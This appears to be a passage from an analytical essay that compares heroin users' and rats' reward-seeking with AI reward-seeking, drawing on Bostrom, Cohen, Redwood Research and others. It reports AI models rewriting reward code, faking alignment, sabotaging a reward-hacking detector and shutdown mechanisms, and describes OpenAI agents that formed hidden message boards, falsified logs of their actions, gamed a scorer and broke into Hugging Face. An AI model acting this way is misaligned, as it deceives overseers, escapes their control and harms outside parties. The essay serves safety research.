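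Most of the first patients were involved in dealing or other crime when they joined. An evaluation in 1998 reported that the number involved in muggings had fallen by about 70%, and the number trafficking hard drugs by more than 80%. In 2000 the criminologists Killias and Aebi considered the effect on the drug market. Swiss dealers relied heavily on users to sell heroin on the street, and a large proportion of the patients had sold drugs to pay for their own. Once they had a prescription, they stopped selling to existing users and recruiting new ones. The patients were perhaps 10 to 15% of Swiss heroin users but may have accounted for 30 to 60% of the demand, so the dealers probably lost many of their best customers as well as their street sellers.

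These are before-and-after comparisons. People often enter treatment when their lives are at their worst, and some of them would have committed fewer crimes a year later anyway. Researchers also had very little information about dropouts, as Ribeaud (2004) points out in *Long-term Impacts of the Swiss Heroin Prescription Trials on Crime*, and they seem the most likely to have gone back to stealing. Still, crime fell by a lot, and every type of data that the evaluators collected showed a drop.

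Randomised trials give a fairer comparison. In the Canadian NAOMI trial, which Eugenia Oviedo-Joekes and colleagues published in 2009, 115 long-term users received heroin to inject at a clinic and 111 received methadone to swallow. All of them had tried other treatment without lasting success. The British RIOTT trial, which John Strang and colleagues published in 2010, took 127 people who were on methadone but still injected street heroin. Besides the heroin and oral methadone groups, it had a third group who injected methadone under the same supervision as the heroin group. *Substitution treatment for opioid addicts in Germany* describes a larger trial, with 1,032 patients in seven cities, in which both groups also received psychological and social support.

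| Share still in treatment | Heroin | Injected methadone | Oral methadone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAOMI, after 12 months | 88% | not tested | 54% |
| RIOTT, after 26 weeks | 88% | 81% | 69% |
| German trial, after 12 months | 67% | not tested | about 40% |

Patients prescribed heroin also used fewer street drugs. In NAOMI, 67% of them cut down on illegal drugs or other illegal activity, compared with 48% of the methadone group. In RIOTT, about 70% of the heroin group had at least half their urine samples free of street heroin in the later months, compared with roughly a third of the injected methadone group and a quarter of the oral methadone group. Marica Ferri and colleagues' 2011 Cochrane review of eight randomised trials likewise found that adding heroin kept more people in treatment and reduced street drug use, though it caused more medical emergencies.

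The evidence on crime is weaker. Ferri and colleagues couldn't combine the trials' crime figures. Individual trials suggested that heroin treatment reduced offending, but offending generally fell in the methadone groups too, and only some trials found a clearly bigger fall with heroin. Most trials of treatment for heroin users are too small to detect changes in offending, according to *Effect of initiating drug treatment on the risk of drug-related poisoning death*. When researchers pooled trials of methadone-type treatment for offenders, only one trial, with 62 people, had figures on later arrests. Its result was compatible with anything from a two-thirds drop to a small rise.

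### Was it the supply or the care?

The comparison groups also received a free and reliable opioid, methadone, along with medical care. When offending falls in both groups, the cause could be the steady supply, the help from staff, or people having joined at a low point. We can't tell which from these trials, because every group received both an opioid and care.

The trials do provide some evidence about which kinds of supply work. In RIOTT, patients injecting methadone were much more likely to keep buying street heroin than patients injecting supplied heroin, although both groups had the same supervision. So relief from withdrawal wasn't all they wanted. NAOMI gave another 25 patients hydromorphone, a different injected opioid, without telling them which drug they were getting, and they did about as well as the heroin group. A substitute can apparently satisfy people if it feels enough like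 heroin. Anyone trying to keep an AI from fighting for control by supplying its reward would also have difficulty finding out what it actually wants.

The effect of supervision is harder to separate from the effect of supply. A heroin patient visits the clinic every day, often more than once, and could lose his place by breaking its rules. His steady supply comes with less time for crime and a reason to follow the rules. He may behave well because he is satisfied, or because he is being careful, like the doctors who phoned in every working day to ask about a urine test.

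In Dutch trials, many patients went back to street heroin when their guaranteed supply ended. The trials, described in *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy*, compared methadone alone with methadone plus heroin for 12 months. Among people who injected heroin, 55.5% of those given both drugs responded well to treatment, compared with 31.2% of those on methadone alone. Among people who inhaled heroin, the figures were 49.7% and 26.9%. Of the 115 patients who had responded well to the prescribed heroin, 94 quickly got worse after they had to give it up at the end of the trial.

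A year of guaranteed heroin had satisfied these people without making them want it less. They had an obvious reason to fight the decision, but the account describes illness and relapse and mentions no attacks on clinics. The former patients in Vancouver who formed an association after losing their heroin also limited themselves to meetings and activism.

This gives the critics some support. The trials measured how much people stole, dealt and used, so they provide good evidence that a reliable supply makes people commit fewer crimes to get their drug. But they provide almost no evidence on whether it makes people less inclined to seize control, because heroin users rarely tried to dominate their suppliers even before anyone offered them a prescription.

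### Rats that have had enough

Some rats limit how much reward they take even when nothing else limits it. Stein and Ray's rats could turn their current up or down, and they kept it fairly steady for hours, one for six and another for four, with the current available in alternate five-minute periods. Both levers delivered the same brief burst, but one raised the strength of later bursts and the other lowered it. A rat that simply wanted as much current as possible would have kept pressing the lever that raised it.

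Rats do something similar with cocaine. Roy Pickens and Travis Thompson found in 1968 that rats injected themselves less often when each injection contained more of the drug. In 1999 Vladimir Tsibulsky and Andrew Norman explained this with a satiety threshold: the rat presses only when the level of cocaine in its body falls below a certain point. If the threshold is S, each injection adds D, and the body clears the drug at rate k, then the time between injections is

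T = (1/k) ln(1 + D/S)

If an injection is a tenth of the threshold, doubling its size makes the rat wait about 1.9 times as long, so its hourly intake hardly changes.

The threshold can move, though. Serge Ahmed and George Koob reported in 1998 that rats with one hour of access to cocaine a day kept their intake steady, while rats with six hours took more and more. They suggested that long access had raised the level at which a rat feels it has had enough. Regulating its drug level from minute to minute also doesn't keep a rat safe, since most of Bozarth and Wise's rats died when they had cocaine around the clock.

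Rats are much harder to satisfy with brain stimulation than with cocaine. A rat may prefer a moderate current, but with an electrode in the right place it will press for that current hundreds of thousands of times, as one did when Valenstein and Beer left it with a lever for 20 days. This is probably because cocaine lingers in the body and half a second of current doesn't, so nothing builds up to make the rat stop. A score in a computer doesn't build up in a body either. Whether an AI could have enough reward depends on how its goals combine successive rewards.

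### Bostrom's reward tokens

In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Byrnes quotes in *Reward button alignment*, Bostrom proposed an AI designed to have enough reward. The developers would reward it with tokens, secret number sequences that they generate before building the AI. The AI would value those exact sequences, so it couldn't get its reward by tampering with a counter. The developers would store the tokens where they could quickly destroy them, and hand them out at a steady rate for as long as the AI cooperated.

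Bostrom also gives the AI a bounded utility function, which means that its satisfaction has a maximum. The first token provides 99% of that maximum, the second provides 99% of what is left, and so on. After n tokens its utility is

U(n) = 1 − 0.01ⁿ

which is 0.99 after one token, 0.9999 after two and 0.999999 after three.

In his example, an AI that rebels has at least a 2% risk of forfeiting the next token, and one that cooperates has a risk below 1%. Suppose that forfeiting a token ends the supply for good. In the worst case for the scheme, a successful rebel gets every token there is, while a loyal AI gets only one. Rebelling is then worth at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, and cooperating is worth at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the AI narrowly favors cooperating. If a loyal AI can expect further tokens, with a 1% risk each time, cooperating is worth about 0.99 and the choice is easier.

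An AI that valued every token equally would instead rebel at the same odds. It could expect about 99 tokens from cooperating before something went wrong, but 980,000 from a rebellion that would secure a million if it succeeded.

Bostrom's main worry about the scheme is that the AI might not trust its operators. It might suspect that they will change their minds, demand more, fail to notice that it has done its part, or become unable to provide the reward. If it puts the total risk at 3% for each token, cooperating is worth only about 0.97, and it should rebel. The scheme also assumes that the operators can tell whether the AI's work is actually good for them; otherwise, they will reward bad work.

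Another problem is that the utility function is bounded, so after three tokens only a millionth of the AI's possible satisfaction is left to offer. If the AI wants only tokens, that is still enough to restrain it, because the stakes are smaller but the odds are the same. But if it has any other wish that matters more to it than that last millionth, the tokens no longer restrain it. An appetite that returned every day, as hunger does, would give the supplier more lasting influence.

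Byrnes finds parts of the proposal dated, because developers can't simply give a modern AI a final goal or a utility function. He thinks they could keep the basic idea by training an AI to want tokens. They might also split control of the tokens so that several people had to agree before releasing one. But he considers this only slightly better than a button on a wall.

### AIs that might settle for little

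Developers may not have to design an AI with modest desires if training produces one. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers find out what their AI wants and provide it if doing so is easy and harmless. The leading example is an AI that wants a grader to give it a high score, because the developers can just enter the score. If the AI wants the score to be used in training, they can run that training on a copy they never put to work.

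The reward here doesn't have to teach the AI anything, so it can be generous. Cotra's objection that an AI always given full marks would stop learning therefore doesn't apply. The developers would give the reward for every job unless they caught the AI undermining their control, and would add a small bonus for good work.

Redwood Research compares such a desire to hunger. Being hungry doesn't make someone a bad person, but most people would lie or steal if they couldn't eat otherwise. Hunger can also make a dog obedient, but only while the dog thinks obeying is the best way to get food. A well-fed dog may be more helpful when the trainer can't see what it is doing, or when there is a spilled bag of food nearby. Similarly, a satisfied AI might do better on work that people can't easily check, because it would no longer need to put effort into looking good.

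To set the guaranteed reward, the developers would offer the AI a real choice between that reward and a 99% chance of whatever it wants most among the things that are easy to provide. They would adjust the reward until the AI was indifferent between the two. If everything it wants is easy to provide, it should then rebel only if its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep providing the reward. That threshold is 99% if it trusts them completely, about 89% if it is 90% confident, and about 50% if it is 50% confident. Distrust therefore weakens this arrangement as much as it weakens Bostrom's tokens.

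Nobody knows whether AIs would reveal what they want. The essay describes two attempts at the procedure with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model mostly denied having preferences of its own, though in one attempt it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. This is very little evidence either way, partly because a summary of the model's reasoning suggests it may have thought wanting reward would look bad.

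Paying an AI regardless of how well it works could also make it lazy. For example, it might give up when its code fails a test for the tenth time. Developers could train it to keep trying, but Redwood Research worries that this could make the AI harder to satisfy with the same payment. Ahmed and Koob's cocaine rats also became harder to satisfy, though the cause would be different in an AI.

Some desires can't be satisfied with limited resources. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a person who wants oxygen and also wants to improve the world. She soon has enough oxygen, but there is always more of the world to improve, so her desires as a whole have no limit. Redwood Research accepts that this objection could be decisive in some cases. If 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy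 and 10% is ambitious, then once the easy part is satisfied, the ambitious part will mostly determine its behavior, although the AI would still hate to lose the rewards it was receiving.

### Other people can pay too

If developers can secure an AI's cooperation with a little reward, their enemies can too. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that a person or another AI could promise such systems reward for helping against the developers. The promise would be easy to believe once the plot looked likely to succeed, because the winner would give up almost nothing by keeping it. A single ambitious copy of a model might recruit many others this way, even if none of them wanted power for itself.

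An AI would be harder to bribe if its developers regularly supplied its reward. If it already gets 99% of what it wants, a plotter can offer at most another 1%, and the AI risks the 99% by accepting. The Swiss patients are an encouraging parallel, because drug dealers could hire them only while they needed heroin, and lost these workers when the clinics provided it. But the patients had little reason to expect the dealers to take power from the Swiss government, whereas an AI that expected its developers to lose control might decide that the plotter was the more reliable supplier.

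### An agent that never feels secure

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable AI would never be content with a supply of reward that people control. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the AI as its reward.

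The AI has two explanations for its past rewards. They may have matched the number on the box or the number that the camera saw, which until now have been the same. The AI can test the two explanations by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. When it does, its reward matches the paper, so from then on it tries to control what the camera sees.

An AI that is rewarded when a camera sees a 1 could hold up a paper with a 1 on it, but someone might take the paper away. So the AI has a reason to remove people's ability to interfere, and then to protect the camera from asteroids and cosmic rays. More energy can always make the camera a little safer, and people need some of that energy to grow food.

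Cohen goes through the argument's six assumptions in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview:

1. The AI is at least as good as people at working out where its reward might come from.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of finding out more.
3. It isn't strongly biased against the idea that its reward comes from the camera.
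4. Testing the idea costs it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it control of its reward against human opposition.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a less capable one if winning is possible.

Several of these assumptions can fail. Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates the second, though he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it. The third probably fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler idea than one about a computer on a planet full of people. The fourth fails for an AI that cares only about its next few rewards, since an experiment would take up too much of that time. The fifth and sixth require the AI to be much more capable than its overseers. Cohen doubts that the argument applies to weaker systems, because people would shut them down if they did anything alarming.

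Turner would reject an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that a trained AI cares about reward at all. Cohen replies that an AI that has to handle unfamiliar tasks can't know in advance what counts as success. If developers put it into one new video game after another, it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. It could then interfere with that observation. This reply is reasonable for an AI that keeps learning its goals from feedback, but weak for one that developers train once and then deploy.

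Other AIs might not keep a dangerous one in check. Cohen thinks a very advanced agent could offer them maximum reward forever if they stayed out of the way, and that they would have no reason to refuse. Redwood Research has a similar worry about bribery. Both worries depend on the overseers also being reward-seekers.

### How much certainty is enough?

Bostrom's bounded utility function would not solve Cohen's problem, because it limits how much reward the AI wants but not how sure the AI wants to be of getting it. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought notes that an AI can value each extra unit of reward less than the last and still maximize expected utility. Such an AI would prefer a 99.9% chance of its modest reward to a 99% chance, all else being equal.

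Cohen gives the example of an AI that could raise its chance of full reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If the AI counts every year equally, this improvement is worth 0.0000009 × 1,000,000 years, or about 11 months of full reward. If it discounts the future by 1% a month, all its future reward is worth only 100 months of reward now, and the same improvement is worth about four minutes.

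An AI with no other concerns would still take the four minutes, because any gain is better than none. An AI that disliked effort, or cared even slightly about the people in its way, might not bother. People are like this. Heroin patients depend on a clinic that politicians could close, and most apparently live with that risk because reducing it would take time and trouble. Cohen says it is unclear how to build this reluctance to spend energy into an agent that picks its actions purely to maximize reward.

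Cohen concedes that an AI that is already almost certain of its reward should hesitate to do things nobody has ever done, such as taking apart its own computer, because they might go wrong. The AI could be wary of some ways of protecting its reward for the same reason. But this caution would only lead it to choose safer ones, and it would come too late to help people who had already lost control.

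Before the AI has taken control, its desire for certainty can work in people's favour. Someone who is 99% sure of being paid tomorrow has a lot to lose from a fight she might not win. Redwood Research is relying on this reasoning, which is a good reason to reward early systems generously. But it protects people only while they are the more reliable source of reward. Redwood Research expects, as Cohen does, that an AI vastly more powerful than humanity would eventually find it safer to take even a reward that people could easily provide by force than to trust them to keep providing it.

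Developers could try to tell the two kinds of AI apart by extending Redwood Research's choice experiment. They could offer an AI a 99% chance of what it wants, then let it give up a little of something else to reach 99.9%, then 99.99%, and see whether it ever stops making the trade. However, Redwood Research cautions that an AI might treat the odds in such a lottery differently from doubts about its own abilities. An AI that seemed satisfied with 99% in the experiment could still attack its developers because it wrongly thought it was certain to win.

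## What artificial agents that pursue reward have done

Cohen's camera, Cotra's Alex and Bostrom's tokens are imaginary, but there is also some evidence from artificial agents. Theorists have worked out what an ideal reward-seeker would do in a simple world, and researchers have caught trained AI models tampering with tests, graders and records. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's computers while trying to pass a test. We can learn from these cases without an analogy with rats, though it is often unclear whether the trained models were pursuing reward or something close to it.

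### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change what comes out. If reward is part of what the agent observes, the agent can set the box to show the maximum reward at every step, whatever is happening outside.

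The paper considers four ideal agents, based on a mathematical description of a perfect learner that no real computer could run. One pursues reward, one pursues a goal defined by what it observes, one tries to predict its next observation correctly, and one tries to learn as much as it can about its world. The first three use the box. The predictor, for example, makes it show something monotonous, which is easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeker mostly leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has made up.

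The reward-seeker doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest behaviour if there is a box. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Honest behaviour is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which assumes that it earns the maximum whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

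P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest behaviour brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent tampers by the time it is 67% sure of the box. If honest behaviour brings 0.9, it tampers by the time it is 91% sure. Higher rewards for honest behaviour can therefore delay the tampering, but an agent that becomes certain of the box will still tamper unless honest behaviour always brings the maximum reward.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a human drug user, except that it can still reason and receive information about the world, because it only has to falsify its reward. The goal-seeker and the predictor also have to falsify their view of the world, so they lose accurate information about it, which is more like what drugs do to people.

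At this stage nothing can harm the agent. Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to overwrite the agent's program. In the case they analyse, the program either stays as it is or becomes a "simpleton" that does the same thing forever and gets no reward. The original program can use the box to get full reward at every step, so it gets maximum reward for exactly as long as it survives. An ideal agent that seeks only reward therefore behaves the same as one that seeks only to survive.

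This is a formal version of the usual reply to Bach's claim that a superintelligence would hack its reward and relax. But Ring and Orseau offer it as an argument rather than a proof, and it applies to an agent that already knows exactly how its world works. They also leave open how the agent would protect itself, suggesting that it might hide, eliminate threats or negotiate. Only eliminating threats sounds much like takeover. An agent that has to learn about its world may also become timid. If it thinks an action could get its program deleted, it may never try that action again, even if the action is harmless, and this could keep it from ever attempting a revolt.

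### Designs with no motive to tamper

Hibbard accepts that the delusion box is exactly analogous to the rat's lever for agents that learn from reward. In both cases an action raises the reward signal directly. But an agent can instead have a goal defined in terms of its model of the world. If it wants the room to be clean, it can work out that a faked picture of a clean room would leave the real one dirty, so it has no reason to use the box. This requires an accurate model. Hibbard thinks that an agent without one has more urgent problems, just as he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

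Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, asked more generally which designs give an agent a motive to tamper. They distinguish changing the program that calculates the reward from falsifying the information that the program receives, as the delusion box does. They count Olds's rats as a real example of the first kind. They say an agent has a motive to bring something about if it can and if doing so would raise its reward. To look for such motives, they diagram what can influence what and check for a route from the agent's actions, through the tampering, to the reward. A motive to tamper requires such a route, but the route doesn't guarantee a motive, because the influence along it might be zero.

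In one example, a robot pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Suppose there are one diamond and three rocks, and the robot can alter the program that calculates its reward so that rocks add to the total. An ordinary reward-maximizer would do that, because it could then get 4 at each step instead of 1. A different robot might judge every possible future by its current program. Under that program, a goal area holding the diamond and all the rocks is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so the robot has no reason to make the change.

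The second robot won't wirehead in this way, but it may resist its developers. If they decide that they wanted rocks after all and try to correct the program, the robot can predict that it would then collect rocks. Its current program gives that outcome a lower score, so the robot has an incentive to block the correction. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version that plans as if its later self will keep using the current program even if the developers change it. That robot has no incentive to prevent the correction or to cause it.

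These three robots could want reward equally badly. Whether they fight over its source depends on how they evaluate a future in which the source has changed, and we can't infer that from the intensity of an addict's craving. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a combination of designs could remove both motives for tampering, however capable the agent. Developers of language models can't choose a design so directly, because they train the model and then have to find out what it learned. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues could still write that existing systems mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously.

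### Language models that tamper with tests

Turner argues that training needn't produce a desire for reward, so we should look at what trained models do. In an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward dishonestly, first by flattery and later by ticking off checklist items it hadn't completed. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote that code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that might have exposed the change. A model that had not been trained on the series never rewrote the code to raise its reward in 100,000 attempts.

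The rate of tampering was about 0.14%, and the experiment used an old model in an artificial setting. It was mainly useful for showing that small dishonest habits can generalize to tampering with the source of reward, without any training on tampering itself.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a more realistic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how developers score a task. The researchers taught a model about some ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its products, choosing tasks they knew were open to these cheats. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded.

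When researchers asked the model about its goals, it reasoned in about half its answers about how to look well behaved while hiding other aims. They also asked it to work on code for a tool to detect reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts. This is similar to an addict disabling a pharmacy's alarm. The sabotage would have made it harder for people to notice and stop the model's cheating, so it fits the definition of defending reward by concealment used here.

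But in runs where MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated on over 99% of the tasks, while its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. So a model can take nearly every chance to earn illegitimate reward without becoming generally hostile to the people who supply it. The hostility seems to have come largely from what the model learned about itself when it cheated against people's wishes. This gives the critics some support, although the result comes from one family of models, and the researchers had deliberately made cheating easy.

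Tests of whether models resist being switched off have given mixed results. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and a colleague at Google DeepMind then told models explicitly that the shutdown took priority over the maths, and the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade later found that some other models still resisted under clear instructions. None of these tests offered the model a reward to protect, and a model that disables a shutdown to finish its maths may just have learned to complete tasks.

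### Would a reward-seeker inform on its copies?

In January 2026 Redwood Research used the term "fitness-seekers" for AIs that want something close to whatever makes training preserve a pattern of behaviour. The term covers AIs that want reward for the whole episode, AIs that want it only for the current action, and influence-seekers, which want to stay in use.

AIs with different motives are hard to tell apart by their ordinary work. When the only reward comes at the end of a job, an AI that wants reward for the whole episode behaves the same as one that wants reward for its current action, until one of them has a chance to seize the reward system. Influence-seekers also do good work, because that keeps them in use.

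Redwood Research suggests what it calls an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over a copy of its own training, in a sealed-off computer, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. This would be like giving Olds's rat the experimenter's switch as well as the lever. An AI that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to use it. An AI that wants to stay in use would decline, but an AI that thought the offer was a trick would also decline. If the developers punish AIs that accept, later ones may learn to distrust such offers.

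These distinctions also affect whether AIs would act together. If developers use one copy of a model to watch another and reward it for accurate reports, a reward-seeking copy would "happily rat out" the other, as Redwood Research puts it in a later essay. An AI that wants its model to stay in use might keep quiet, since a report could lead the developers to withdraw the model. Events at OpenAI that summer give some idea of how real agents treat each other.

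### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running several models through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise an agent, meaning one run of a model, has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent has its own exercise, a sealed-off computer and a limited budget. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises are unintentionally impossible, because the chosen flaw doesn't give access to the flag.

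The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Cotra also invented Alex. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within an hour of the first message on their main board, one agent had suggested how to work out the correct flag for any exercise without solving it. Another soon confirmed that this worked.

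The agents could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents spent the next few days researching how to fool one that didn't exist. They tried to replace the impossible exercises with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and interfere with the scoring.

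Some of the agents thought that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material showing how the scorer worked. On 11 July they broke into its systems, and about 700 agents joined in. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, which makes sense since the agents could already produce the answers. Early accounts, such as Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, had supposed that the agents were looking for the answer key.

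A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators couldn't find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI had launched, but most of the others probably never found the message board and so never had to decide whether to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused. No study has found that anywhere near 90% of heroin users join a criminal plot when someone suggests it.

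### Agents that gave up their own chance

Many of the experiments that the agents ran on the scorer could only help other agents. For instance, to learn what happened when an agent submitted its answer, one agent had to submit its own, which would end its run. An agent might also have to risk permanently breaking its own exercise. Several agreed to do this, often under pressure from others.

Most of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they believed that an agent that had seen the worked-out flag would fail the imaginary check. They called such agents "poisoned". One poisoned agent with a very large budget left hesitated before agreeing to end its run. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

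Another agent had proposed this kind of experiment but backed out when its own turn came. It estimated that the test had at least a 10% chance of ruining its run and less than a 5% chance of being useful. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra described the agents' altruism as limited, because they would take a loss for a large benefit to the group but not for a small one.

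The simplest picture of a reward-seeker, a system that wants only its own score, does not easily explain this. Such a system might hand in its work early if it thought its score was already zero, but it would gain nothing by doing so. These agents behaved more like members of a team. Wijk and colleagues report that one OpenAI researcher told them that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that OpenAI may have given groups of agents a shared reward.

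Patel says no agent reported the others to OpenAI. That isn't a good test of Redwood Research's prediction, because nobody had offered the agents any reward for informing.

The cooperation was quite structured. One agent with an unusually large budget sent out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point done work it had started. In its later essay, Redwood Research worries about this sort of spread, in which a single copy takes up an ambitious goal and passes it to others through shared memory or messages. If that happens, it may not matter much that most copies begin with small, selfish aims.

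### Did they try to control their reward?

Hugging Face did not control the agents' scores, so the attack on it was more like a heroin user burgling a stranger than one taking over his dealer's business. The agents also acted against OpenAI, which did control their scores. At least 20% of them expressed an interest in falsifying the records of what they had done, and about 7% managed it in small trials. They were trying to deceive the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, adds that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But people would have read the same records, and the investigators had to work from them.

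All this goes well beyond anything Olds's rats did, and it resembles the forged prescriptions and hidden tablets of human patients. Unlike an individual addict's efforts, it also involves hundreds of skilled accomplices who agree almost at once.

But the agents don't seem to have aimed for lasting control over their scores. Each was trying to pass one exercise and would have had no further use for the scoring system after that. They reacted mildly when Hugging Face cut them off. One agent took the error message to mean heavy traffic and decided to wait. Another told the board that its access no longer worked and that this line of work was dead. These reactions are rather like that of the rat that pressed a lever that no longer worked seven times and went to sleep, although most of the agents that had led the attack were no longer running when the access was cut off.

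The calm may also have been temporary. Wijk and colleagues looked only at events up to 13 July, and OpenAI has described agents breaking into more of its systems during the following week. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra recounts OpenAI's report that on 19 July agents running on a different model found the old messages, built on them, and swapped in the easier exercises. So the project continued after the agents that began it had stopped, though none of them seems to have planned that.

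Cotra finds the agents' motives much closer to takeover than anything she had seen six months earlier. Back then, a typical cheating model spent minutes editing a test file. These agents worked for days, and some of their projects might have taken weeks. They also collected things that might be generally useful, such as better access to the internet, without a definite plan for using them. This can fairly be called a motive for power, but the power was still a means to a passing grade. We also can't infer much from their not attempting anything bigger, because they had no realistic chance of keeping control of OpenAI's computers against its staff.

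### Other explanations

The agents may not have been pursuing reward. Patel pointed out that ExploitGym was a test, not part of training, so passing it would bring no reward. Cotra replied that a model that tried hard only in training would be useless, and its developers would have discarded it. If she is right, the agents were pursuing something that had accompanied reward in training, such as passing whatever test they were given. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quoted a similar description of the incident as "pursuing task-success-based goals in unintended ways".

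The distinction made no difference to the people at Hugging Face, but it matters for predicting what comes next, because an agent that wants to pass the current test has no reason to care who controls later scores.

Persistence may explain much of the agents' behavior. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent", and many had exercises that could not be solved honestly. Cotra mentions that OpenAI had also seen an agent break out and cheat on a biology task whose essential tool was missing, so she thinks the impossibility of the exercises mattered more than their focus on hacking. But persistence can't explain everything, because some of the agents that helped had exercises they could have solved.

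Some of the behaviour was probably habit. OpenAI's models had been making unauthorised message boards during training since May, and Cotra says that OpenAI's report suggests training had rewarded this and some attempts to break out of sealed-off computers. Patel compared such habits to a smoker repeatedly stepping outside for a cigarette, and contrasted them with studying a grader and planning how to fool it. The agents seem to have done both. Training can't have rewarded the whole plan, because no attack on Hugging Face had ever been part of training. Hogarth similarly concluded that human drug users have habits but mostly choose and plan.

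The agents may also have been following orders. After they reached the board, other agents sent them requests and assignments, which they may have treated as legitimate instructions. That would help explain why so many joined so quickly. An agent that is only obeying instructions isn't pursuing reward, but it could be just as dangerous if it takes orders from one that is.

Wijk and colleagues can't fully separate these explanations, partly because the transcripts ran to millions of words and they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they admit that they might not have noticed. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, although they say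 the report discloses any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

Researchers could run the same agents again on exercises they can solve, or tell them exactly how the scorer works and see whether they still look for it. Developers could also give them Redwood Research's honest test. Nobody outside OpenAI can run these tests on the main model from the attack, and OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers can't either, because it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.
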